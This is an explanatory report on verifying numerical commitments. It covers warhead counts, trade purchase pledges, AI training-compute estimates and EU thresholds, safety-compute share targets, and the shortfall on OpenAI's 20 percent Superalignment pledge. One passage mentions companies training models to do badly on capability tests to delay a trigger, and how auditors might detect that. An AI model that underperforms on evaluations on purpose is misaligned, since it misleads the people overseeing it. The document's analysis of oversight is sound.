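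Private estimates cannot replace a treaty count. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimated that Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads in January 2026, up from 1,588 in 2022, and that the United States had about 1,770, according to UNIAN's *Рекорд за 9 років* (2026). Both totals are above the New START limit of 1,550, but SIPRI counts weapons stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted one warhead per bomber.

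Excluding bombers, SIPRI estimates that Russia has 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines, for a total of 1,596, which is 46 above the treaty limit. Such a small gap doesn't prove a breach, because analysts have to assume how many warheads each missile carries. If 50 missiles carry three warheads each and the analysts assumed four, their estimate is 50 too high. The figures also date from just before the treaty expired, so they don't cover what either country has done since.

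The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the two governments agree to make remote observation easier, since neither is likely to admit inspectors soon. Each country could use satellites to verify the other's missile launchers and track the number and location of its heavy bombers. This would work much better for a limit on launchers than for one on warheads.

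## Are purchase and investment figures met? Trade deals since 2020

Traded goods are easier to count than warheads because customs offices on both sides record what crosses the border. In January 2020 the United States and China agreed on a legally binding target for Chinese purchases, to be checked against such records. China missed it by a wide margin. Several governments have since offered the United States similar or larger figures with much less legal force.

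### Phase One

The *Economic and Trade Agreement* (2020), known as Phase One, halted the escalation of the trade war President Trump began in 2018. Under the agreement, China "shall ensure" that its purchases of listed American goods and services in 2020 and 2021 exceed their 2017 level by "no less than $200 billion". The wording is softer elsewhere in the same chapter, where the two governments only "project" that purchases will keep rising from 2022 to 2025, and China "will strive" to buy another $5 billion of farm products a year.

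Either government could take a complaint up to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier. If the two officials failed to agree, the complaining government could suspend one of its own obligations or take another proportionate measure. The other government could not retaliate if it thought the measure was taken in good faith. If it thought the measure was taken in bad faith, its remedy was to leave the agreement. No court or arbitrator was involved, so China's legal duty was backed mainly by the US right to take such measures.

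The governments agreed to judge the result by official Chinese and American trade data, and to consult if the two conflicted. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute, used both sets of data to count goods purchases each month in *US-China phase one tracker* (Bown 2021). He divided each annual target by month to see whether China was on pace. The agreement had no monthly targets, so a shortfall partway through the year was not a breach, but it was a good predictor of the annual result. By the end of June 2020, China had bought 54 percent of what an even pace required, and by the end of the year it had bought 59 percent of the annual target.

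The final account is in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (Bown 2022):

| Category | Extra purchases promised | Share of total commitment bought |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | $77.7 billion | 59% |
| Energy | $52.4 billion | 37% |
| Services | $37.9 billion | 52% |
| Farm products | $32.0 billion | 83% |
| All | $200 billion | 57% |

China committed to buy $502.4 billion in total, which was two years of purchases at the 2017 level plus the extra $200 billion. It bought $288.8 billion, which was $13.6 billion less than two years of purchases at the 2017 level.

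### What legal force added

The pandemic explains part of the failure. Travel had made up more than half of American services exports to China, and it fell by 90 percent in 2020. Other parts of the target were probably out of reach anyway. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had already cut aircraft sales, and carmakers had moved production for China out of the United States to avoid the trade war's tariffs. Energy companies reportedly told the Trump administration in the month of the signing that they lacked the capacity to export so much, and a legal duty could not give them that capacity.

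Some evidence suggests that the target influenced what China bought. The agreement left out products that made up about 27 percent of American goods exports in 2017, and exports of these did even worse than exports of the listed products. Bown suggests that China had little reason to buy goods that didn't count toward the target. But the comparison is weak because many of the excluded products were waste and scrap. It also can't separate the effect of a legal duty from the effect of a published number.

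The Biden administration complained about the shortfall but imposed no new tariffs over it. In October 2025, almost four years after the deadline, the second Trump administration opened a Section 301 investigation into whether China had kept the agreement. In 1987, the United States had imposed tariffs on Japan within eight months over a figure Japan had never promised to reach. The difference probably has more to do with how much China and Japan could each retaliate than with the legal status of the figures.

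### The European chip figure

The EU's figure of at least $40 billion for American AI chips has neither a deadline nor a baseline. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) gives it as a total for the EU's "computing centres", not as an increase over existing purchases. The currency is also uncertain, because the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU-US Joint Statement* gives the amount as €40 billion, which is about $43 billion at the rate the Commission used for its energy figure.

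The Commission linked the purchase to its AI Factories, a network of publicly supported computing centers. The most important step since then was the opening, on July 30, 2026, of a tender for up to seven much larger sites called AI Gigafactories. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four sites need at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three need at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. At $40,000 per chip, those minimums would cost $24 billion, and the EU would need another 400,000 chips to reach its figure.

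The consortia that build the new sites, not public bodies, will buy these chips. The EU's supercomputing body and several member states will buy computing time at the sites, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The consortia may choose any supplier from Europe or "likeminded countries", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), so the tender doesn't oblige them to buy American. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm as a follow-up to the trade deal. The letters' stated purpose is to make sure that the consortia can get hardware, which is not a promise to buy it.

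The tender is also running late. Bids for the larger sites were due on December 3, 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the other sites to February 4, 2027, to give member states time to approve their share of the money. Winners have up to 18 months from signing to start operating. According to Open Future, the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion so far, and the rest depends on its next long-term budget. In the CEPA analysis, Chavez expected the easiest way to reach $40 billion would be to let the purchases run well past 2028.

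Private companies are moving faster. Soares (2026), in *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine its Own Chip Strategy*, lists 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data center that the French developer Mistral plans near Paris, and nearly 10,000 for Deutsche Telekom in Munich. The British company Nscale is starting with more than 12,600 at a Portuguese site for Microsoft and plans to expand to over 66,000. It is unclear whether a site that a British company runs for an American customer counts as one of the EU's computing centers.

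Customs data would be little help in checking the total. American companies design the chips, but factories in Asia make them, so statistics based on country of origin would not show most of them as American goods. The sellers' invoices would be better evidence, but the joint statement gives outsiders no right to see them.

In October 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said Brussels was keeping its commitments, especially on tariffs, energy purchases and investment. ABC Color's *Sefcovic destaca estabilización del comercio UE-EE.UU. y alerta del déficit con China* (2026), which reports his remarks, doesn't mention chips. As of early December, the chip figure is backed by an unfinished tender, three letters of intent and private orders that may or may not count.

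### Purchases that governments don't make

A government can commit to a purchase only if it is the buyer or can direct the buyer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said that the EU "will purchase" $750 billion of American energy, but European energy companies decide where they buy oil and gas. Corlin (2025), in *The EU and US have shaken hands on a trade deal*, points out that the EU lacks the legal capacity to make such commitments. The European Commission described itself as a facilitator of the energy purchases. It based the $600 billion investment figure on plans that companies and business associations had described to it, so companies would presumably have invested part of that money without a deal.

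Krugman points out in *Fossil Fool* that China's government, unlike European governments, can tell companies where to put their money. Even with that power and a legal duty under Phase One, China bought none of the extra $200 billion. Bown thinks the agreement may have shifted demand from private Chinese firms to state-owned ones, because it left China's retaliatory tariffs in place.

Governments can push private buyers indirectly, with subsidies, tariff cuts or restrictions on other suppliers, such as the EU's phase-out of Russian gas. European spending on American energy rose by almost 38 percent to about $82 billion in the period to September 2026, according to a Daily Caller report summarized by Demmig (2026) in *Energiereport, USA*. If that covers only nine months, the annual rate is about $109 billion, less than half of the $250 billion annual target. Gijs, Munster and colleagues (2026),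 in *All the trade promises the EU and the US never meant to keep*, call the energy target unrealistic from the start.

About two-thirds of the increase came from higher prices caused by the Iran war, so roughly $15 billion of the extra $22.5 billion bought no extra energy. Shipments of American liquefied gas to Europe hardly changed. A country can get closer to a target set in dollars just by paying higher prices. Phase One had the same flaw, because a fall in oil prices in 2020 reduced the recorded value of China's purchases. A newer American deal with China avoids this problem by setting a target for coal in tonnes. Business Today's *US China trade deal* (2026) reports that China agreed in September to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028.

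### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's figure, $550 billion of investment in the United States by January 19, 2029, the last full day of Trump's term, is in a September 2025 memorandum of understanding that disclaims any legally binding rights or obligations. Unlike the European figures, it has a mechanism for carrying out the investments. The US president chooses projects on the advice of an American committee, and Japan then has at least 45 business days to provide the money. Japan may decline, but the United States may then raise its tariffs on Japanese goods to a level it chooses.

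Japan's government has more control over its figure than the EU has over private investment, because public lenders can supply much of the money. What counts as investment is less clear. Ryosei Akazawa, Japan's negotiator, said in July 2025 that only 1 or 2 percent of the total would be equity and that the rest would be loans and guarantees. In February 2026, the two governments announced the first three projects, worth about $36 billion, or 6.5 percent of the total. Most of that was for a gas-fired power plant in Ohio. An outsider can add up such announcements but would need the lenders' accounts to find out how much Japan has paid. American statistics on foreign direct investment leave out most loans between unrelated parties.

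South Korea promised $350 billion in a similar memorandum in November 2025, of which $200 billion is cash and $150 billion is for shipbuilding. The cash payments can't exceed $20 billion a year, so they will take at least ten years. South Korea can ask to change the amount and timing if the payments threaten to destabilize its currency. The government argued that parliament didn't need to ratify the memorandum because it was not binding, but the government did need a law to set up the investment fund.

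Under Taiwan's January 2026 deal, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion, and the government is to guarantee at least $250 billion of credit for further investment. The guarantees may cost Taiwan little. If the government guarantees a $10 billion loan for a factory and the borrower repays the bank, the government pays nothing.

The announcement described the companies' investments as new, but Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said they included $100 billion that the chip maker TSMC had announced in March 2025. That would mean 40 percent of the companies' share had been announced before Taiwan signed. TSMC's financial reports can show what it spends on its American factories, but not what it would have spent without the deal.

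### Chips for the Gulf

The figures for the Gulf states are limits on what the US would let them import rather than promises to buy. Exporting advanced AI chips there requires a US license, so the US government can hold up a sale that buyer and seller both want. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers there.

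In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. G42's allowance was about a third of what it would have received in one year under the reported agreement. Separately, Microsoft said it had licenses to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100 chips to the Emirates, although it was sending newer and much faster chips. If each newer chip counted as ten A100s, the licenses would cover 6,040 physical chips.

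The US government can check the Gulf figures more easily than the European one because it has license records, but it doesn't publish most of them. A license shows only what a company may ship, so finding out how many chips are running in Abu Dhabi would still require delivery records or inspections of the data centers.

### The tariffs behind the figures

When the EU named its figures, the United States was threatening 30 percent tariffs on all imports from the EU. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* describes the EU's chip and investment pledges as designed to avoid higher American tariffs and export controls. Lutnick warned Taiwan's chip makers that they would probably face 100 percent tariffs if they didn't build in the United States.

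The clearest recent threat over slow delivery was against South Korea. On January 26, 2026, Trump announced he was raising tariffs on South Korean cars, lumber, medicines and other goods from 15 to 25 percent because the National Assembly had not enacted the deal. South Korea had not missed a payment, and no text made the investment legally binding. The Assembly passed the investment law in March. One case can't show how often such threats work, but this one supports the Japanese negotiators' old fear that a non-binding figure gives a stronger party something to enforce.

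By the time the law passed, part of the threat had lost its legal basis. On February 20, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the US Supreme Court held that the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow the president to impose tariffs. Trump had used the Act to set the country-by-country "reciprocal" rates, which he could change almost overnight. The ruling did not affect his tariffs on particular products, such as cars, which rest on a different law. Cars are one of South Korea's largest exports to the United States, which may be why the Assembly still passed the law.

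The ruling slowed broad tariff threats but did not prevent them. The administration first used a law that allows temporary tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days. It then opened Section 301 investigations to support longer-lasting tariffs, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos's *ΗΠΑ - ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek newspaper's summary of POLITICO reporting. Section 301 requires officials to investigate a foreign practice and consult the other government before acting, which gives that government time to prepare its case or its own retaliation.

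The EU kept its figures after the ruling. It passed the tariff cuts it had promised, but reserved the right to suspend them if the United States broke its side of the deal. The United States had agreed to cap tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent, but has not fully complied. In 2025 the European Commission used cheese to illustrate the benefit of the cap, comparing a 15 percent tariff on European cheese with 24.9 percent on cheese from countries without a cap. According to inSüdthüringen's *Zollkonflikt* (2026), an EU official said in July 2026 that the tariff on European cheese was almost 25 percent, although about 93 percent of EU exports were within the limit.

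In November the United States proposed a new 15 percent tariff on EU imports, inSüdthüringen reported. The EU accepted the same rate in 2025 when it named its chip, energy and investment figures, so the Supreme Court's ruling may change the tariff's legal basis more than its size.

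## Can a compute figure be checked?

Outsiders can estimate roughly how much compute an AI company has and how much it used to train a model. They can't tell what share went to a particular purpose, such as safety research, unless the company opens its records, and even then the figure depends on how someone classifies the work. Invoices could show whether Europe has bought $40 billion of chips, but not how the buyers used the chips.

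### What a checker has to establish

Suppose a company announces that it used 25 percent of its compute for safety research last year. It says it had 125,000 chips, each chip ran for 8,000 hours, and safety researchers used 250 million of those 1 billion chip-hours. A checker has to establish how many chips the company had, how long they ran, who used them and for what purpose.

A mistake at any step changes the share. If the company left out 25,000 chips that it rented abroad and ran for the same number of hours, the total was 1.2 billion chip-hours and the share was 21 percent. If the chips ran for only 7,000 hours each, the total was 875 million and the share was 29 percent. If another firm rented 240 million of the chip-hours, the company's own total was 760 million and the share was 33 percent. If 60 million of the safety team's chip-hours went into improving the product, the share was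 19 percent.

Power meters and purchase records can help establish how many chips ran and for how long. Identifying who ran them requires contracts or billing records, and no instrument measures what the chips were used for.

### Estimating a training run

Researchers have the most practice working out how many operations it took to train a single model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares two ways of doing this.

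One uses the formula given earlier, based on chips, running time, top speed and utilization (the fraction of top speed achieved). The other starts from the model and its data. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into short pieces called tokens. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. So:

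training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra work that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 percent more.

A compute figure can be checked against the hardware used and the length of the training run. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If Meta had reported a 20-day run, at least one of the figures would have to be wrong, because the chips would have had to run faster than their top speed.

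Utilization is often the least certain part of an outsider's estimate. It typically lies between 20 and 60 percent for language models, so someone who knew only that 16,384 such chips had run for 67 days would put the total anywhere from 1.9 to 5.7 × 10^25 operations. Even this threefold range places the run above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations and below California's threshold of 10^26. A rough estimate can therefore show which side of a threshold a model is on if the model is far from it.

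The model-based method can also go wrong when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent models do. The formula should count only the parameters used. A checker who counted all the parameters of a model that uses a tenth of them would overestimate its compute tenfold. Erben and colleagues report that when researchers have had to guess some of the inputs, the two methods have usually agreed and have differed by at most a factor of two.

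### The 30 percent margin

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how AI companies should estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act. A company may use any method if, in its best judgment, the estimate is accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The Commission allows this partly because companies sometimes have to estimate before training has finished. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty in the estimate.

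The 30% margin matters most near a threshold. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. If a company estimates 9 × 10^24 operations, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the model may exceed the threshold even though the reported figure is below it.

The guidelines are non-binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

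The Commission's 30 percent applies to the total compute for one model, and a company could not easily use that total to work out the share used for safety. The total covers computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. But it is allowed to leave out evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and exploratory research. Much safety work consists of these activities, so a company could report its training compute correctly and leave out most of its safety team's work.

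Compute estimates also become more accurate closer to the training run. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer planning its infrastructure 3 to 12 months before a run has only a very uncertain idea of the total compute. It has a good estimate in the last two weeks before the run, and knows the final figure only when training ends, typically two to six months after it began. A target for next year's compute therefore needs a report after the year ends as well as a forecast at the start.

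### What each method can show

| Method | How many chips | How much they ran | Who ran them | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company declaration | As claimed | As claimed | As claimed | As claimed |
| Chip sales records | Good evidence for new chips | No | Only the first buyer | No |
| Power use and satellite images | Roughly | Roughly, from power use | Often the owner, rarely the tenant | No |
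| On-site inspection | Yes, at the sites visited | Only with logs or meters | Only with contracts or logs | No |
| Cloud providers' records | Yes, for rented chips | Yes | Yes | Training or not, at best |
| Auditors with internal access | Yes | Yes | Yes | By judgment |
| Reporting built into hardware | Yes, for equipped chips | Yes | Partly | The kind of computation, not the reason for it |

A declaration is more useful if the company has to calculate its figure in two ways. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both a hardware-based and a model-based estimate, and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that something is wrong. A regulator could also look for models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. These comparisons catch careless errors, but a company that invents a consistent set of numbers can pass them. To rule that out, the regulator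 or someone it trusts needs direct access to the hardware.

Sales of the most advanced chips are easier to trace than sales of most industrial goods, because few firms make these chips. But a sales record doesn't show whether the buyer later smuggled a chip abroad, resold it or rented it out. Governments can also ask companies to report large clusters. A 2023 US executive order did so for clusters with a top speed above 10^20 operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

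Power use gives a rough check on those records. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a site that draws 140 megawatts is running about 100,000 chips. A checker who assumed 2 kilowatts per chip would estimate only 70,000. Satellite images can show that a site exists and how fast it is growing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think outside observation can reveal the broad shape of another country's computing, such as its investment in chips and power plants, but can't reliably reveal the details of what it computes. Even an inspector inside the building can count the chips without learning what they computed months earlier.

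Cloud providers' billing records show who rented which chips and for how long. A customer who rents tens of thousands of closely connected chips for weeks is probably training a large model, but could hide a large run by splitting it among several providers. Compute figures are also harder for European regulators to check because about three quarters of data centers are outside Europe. If the cloud provider and the AI developer belong to the same company, the provider's records are not independent evidence.

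Auditors with internal access can see all of this and also ask the researchers what they were doing. Such access is new and still limited. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six in the company for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors' listed access includes unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but not records of compute use. They are examining whether models behave safely, not auditing a percentage. Apollo's terms would still suit a compute audit fairly well, because OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable.

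### How far off reporting by hardware is

If chips recorded their own activity in a form their owners couldn't alter, checkers would rely much less on what the company reports. Erben and colleagues think such a system could be very effective against underreporting and hidden training runs. As of 2025, the technology was not available, and using it everywhere would require governments, chip makers, cloud providers and AI developers to work together.

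Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about the computations in each other's data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. Under one scheme, states would install special-purpose verification devices in data centers. They would also build a data center that all of them had checked and trusted, where they could run tests on confidential records without revealing the records to each other.

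Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that the agreement must also cover. A government that only wants to check companies on its own territory has an easier task, because it can order them to admit auditors. The five years also start only when the work begins. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urged the US government to speed up the development of verification technology, and warned that their preferred way of slowing AI research would be impossible without preparation now.

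Chip design could settle one question about what compute is used for. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that chip makers switch to "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes the plan as a ten-year pause built into the technology. A checker who found only such chips at a site would not need to ask whether anyone had trained a frontier model there. But the checker could not use the chips to tell safety research from product work, since both involve running existing models.

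### Why shares by purpose are harder than totals

A compute total is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and a checker can estimate it from purchases, electricity use and running time. If a company says it has 50,000 chips but its data centers draw enough power for 150,000, the claim is doubtful even if the company's logs support it.

To check what share of compute went to a given purpose, someone has to sort every job the chips ran, and much of the work fits more than one category. For example, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but also makes it more helpful and easier to sell. Suppose such training takes 100 million of a company's 1 billion chip-hours, and undisputed safety research takes another 150 million. The safety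 share is 25 percent if the training counts and 15 percent if it doesn't. Both figures come from the same accurate logs, much as Japan and the United States calculated shares of 19 and 13 percent for the same chip market.

Better measurement doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. Erben and colleagues point out that hardware records capture total compute but can't show which activities used it. A company could keep separate chips for separate activities, though this would be somewhat less efficient. The model-based method can assign operations to a particular technique, but one technique can serve more than one purpose, as training on people's ratings does.

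The company also decides which projects count toward the target. It has a reason to include borderline ones, just as a government has a reason to count roads as defense spending, and its managers know far more about the projects than a regulator does.

### Checking publication instead of purpose

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes a way around the problem of judging purpose. The group, which studies how AI might develop, wants the US government to be able to slow the most advanced AI research. In one option, the law would set binding minimums for how each leading company uses its compute, such as 70 percent for serving outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

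The auditors would check that the company had published the results and, with some approved exceptions, the code, so they would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company could use its safety allocation to make better products, but it would pay for all the computing, and publication would share the benefits with its competitors. The proposal relies on this disincentive to keep product research out of the safety allocation.

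For a company with 1 billion chip-hours, the auditors would look for 250 million chip-hours of work with published results. If they found 250 million in the safety account, but 20 million of those had no publication or approved exception, 23 percent of the company's chip-hours would count. They would still need the company's internal records, because a published paper doesn't prove how much computing went into it. A company short of ideas could also rerun the same experiment ten times and publish every result. Requiring publication would make companies less likely to put product research in the safety allocation, but it wouldn't ensure that the safety research was good.

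The proposal also lets companies donate compute to independent AI safety organizations. These donations may be the easiest part to check, because the recipient has its own record of what it received and little reason to confirm a donation it didn't receive.

Some of the 70 percent for customers could also end up serving another purpose, though this problem is milder. An outside firm could rent a model, use it to produce training data and sell the data to the developer, which could then train its next model on it. AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Its auditors would have to check those promises as well.

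Requiring publication has considerable drawbacks. Safety research is most useful when it examines a company's newest systems, but researchers might avoid those systems if they had to publish the code. The group would let researchers ask the auditors for permission to withhold more, which would bring back some of the judgment that publication was supposed to replace. The group is unsure how to balance these concerns, and suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it for product research. The minimum could rise to 25 percent once the system was working.

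Some product research would still get through. In modeling the policy's effects, the group assumes that safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute devoted to capabilities research, which doubles the effective allocation. The group also concedes that a fixed percentage slows progress mostly at lower levels of capability, while it would rather gain time later, when the systems are more dangerous.

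Mandatory publication could also reduce the United States' lead over China, because it would give Chinese developers more to learn from. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. Both estimates of the gap depend on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. The ChinaTalk article also predicts that limits on compute would use up a sizeable part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

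### A target with a trigger

ptd (2026) proposed a milder version in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, posted on the forum LessWrong on November 19. ptd asked companies to commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time AI reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many tests of AI ability. The share would rise as models improved further. As a fallback, ptd suggested that governments press companies to make such commitments.

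The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where ptd says safety often takes 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The score of 205 comes from comparing the damage from nuclear disasters and AI attacks. The worst nuclear disaster cost about $700 billion, while ptd puts the most damaging AI attack so far at $3 billion to $6 billion, at a time when the strongest public model scored 169. The post assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. Reaching $700 billion would take about seven or eight doublings, which gives a score between 203 and 208. The post calls this assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, so 205 is best read as a rough figure with an illustrative rationale.

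| | AI Futures Project | ptd |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Required by law | Voluntary commitment |
| Safety share | 25 percent, perhaps starting at 5 | 25 percent, rising later |
| Limit on other research | Yes, through the 70 percent for customers | None |
| When it applies | When the government decides | At 205 on the capability index |
| What a checker must measure | Compute shares and publication | Compute share, its purpose and the index |

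The commitment is easier to obtain because it requires less. A company could give 25 percent of its compute to safety and use the other 75 percent for more capable models. The post says the figure looks like a bad joke beside plans that limit all research to under 20 percent of compute, but defends it as something that could happen and set a precedent.

Before checking the 25 percent, a checker would also have to establish whether AI has reached 205. Outsiders can test public models, but a company may use a stronger model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If the trigger is the best public model, a company can postpone its commitment by holding a model back. If internal models count, an outside checker needs permission to test them.

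The score can also be wrong. If it has an error of 3 points either way, a model that scores 203 could have a true score anywhere from 200 to 206, and the company could reasonably say the trigger hasn't been reached. Some companies might train a model to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project, which wants to use a similar index to adjust its minimums, thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

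Perplexity, the measure that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed for common limits, would have a similar problem if it were used as a trigger. The same model gets different scores on different texts, so companies would have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data. A calendar date would be much easier to check than either measure, though it would not reflect how capable the models had become.

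### When nobody can show a miss

A margin of error can make it impossible to tell whether a company met its compute target. Suppose a company aims to give safety research 25 percent of its compute and reports 22 percent, but the reported figure could be wrong by 30 percent either way. The Commission accepts that margin for a model's training compute but has set none for shares of compute, so this is only an illustration. The true share could be anywhere from 15.4 percent (22 × 0.7) to 28.6 percent (22 × 1.3), or from almost 10 percentage points below the target to more than 3 above it.

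A smaller margin narrows the range of reports that settle nothing:

| Error either way | A report shows a miss of the 25 percent target if it is below | A report shows success if it is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 23.8 percent | 26.3 percent |
| 10 percent | 22.7 percent | 27.8 percent |
| 30 percent | 19.2 percent | 35.7 percent |

To show that a company reporting 22 percent had missed 25, the error would have to be below about 13.6 percent.

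The reported share could be more or less accurate than this, depending on where the errors come from. If the company overestimates utilization by the same proportion on all its chips, its safety compute and total compute are both too high by that proportion, and the share is still right. If the two figures come from different sources, the errors can compound. For example, if the true safety figure is 30 percent lower than reported and the true total is 30 percent higher, a reported share of 22 percent should be about 12 percent.

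A drafter can avoid much of this by defining both figures in chip-hours taken from the same logs, so that nobody needs to estimate utilization or count operations. The clause could also weight each hour by the chip's published top speed to stop a company from meeting the target with its slowest chips. This weighting adds little uncertainty.

The clause should also specify what happens when the measurement is uncertain. Someone who sues over a broken contract normally has to prove the breach. With a 30 percent margin of error, a company that promised 25 percent could then report 19.3 percent without anyone being able to prove a breach. If the company instead has to prove that it reached 25 percent, it must report almost 36. A third option is to apply the target to the measured share, by promising "at least 25 percent, as calculated by the method in the annex." A result of 22 percent then misses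 the target, because the parties have agreed to accept the calculated figure. They still need an auditor to check that the logs are genuine and that the company followed the method.

A company that "aims for" 25 percent can use the same annex. An annex can't fully define safety research, but it can keep disputed work from being hidden in a single percentage. The company in the earlier example could report 15 percent for research that is clearly about safety and list separately the 10 percent it used for training on people's ratings. Readers who count that training as safety work would conclude that the company reached 25 percent, and other readers would see that it reached only 15.

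## Are AI companies' numerical pledges met?

No leading AI company appears to publish its safety compute in that much detail, so outsiders rely on leaks and on what the companies choose to say. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, the best known, has not yet reached its deadline. Most other promises by AI companies contain no figure, though researchers have checked some of them more thoroughly.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

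On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

The figure is exact, and the four-year period ends in July 2027. The figure is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but OpenAI did not state that amount in its announcement, and "secured" could include chips ordered but not yet received. OpenAI promised the compute for work on the problem, rather than to the team itself. It called the team its chief bet but expected "many teams to contribute", and it described safety work on existing products such as ChatGPT as additional.

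OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The sources, who disagreed about when the shortage began, were anonymous, and some feared losing their shares in the company if they spoke openly. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

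The team never learned how to calculate its share either. One source told Kahn that the promise could have meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team got about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the commitment. In their letter, which Senator Brian Schatz's office published, they asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a figure. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the company said it would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research "over multiple years".

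The next day, Altman posted a pledge of "at least 20%" for safety efforts "across the entire company", according to Windows Central. He presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, but the July pledge was for controlling superintelligent systems, and widening the purpose to safety in general made the target easier to meet. He also left out the words "secured to date". Read literally, that omission made the target much harder to meet.

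### Why the base matters

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and tripled it every year. If a unit that runs for a year supplies one unit-year, the four years supply 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 unit-years. The amount OpenAI owes depends on how one reads the pledge:

| Reading | Owed over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's capacity | 800 unit-years | 20% |
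| A fifth of the starting capacity, running throughout | 80 unit-years | 2% |
| A fifth of the first year's supply, spread over four years | 20 unit-years | 0.5% |

The original wording fits the second and third readings better than the first, but most people who heard "20 percent of compute" probably assumed the first.

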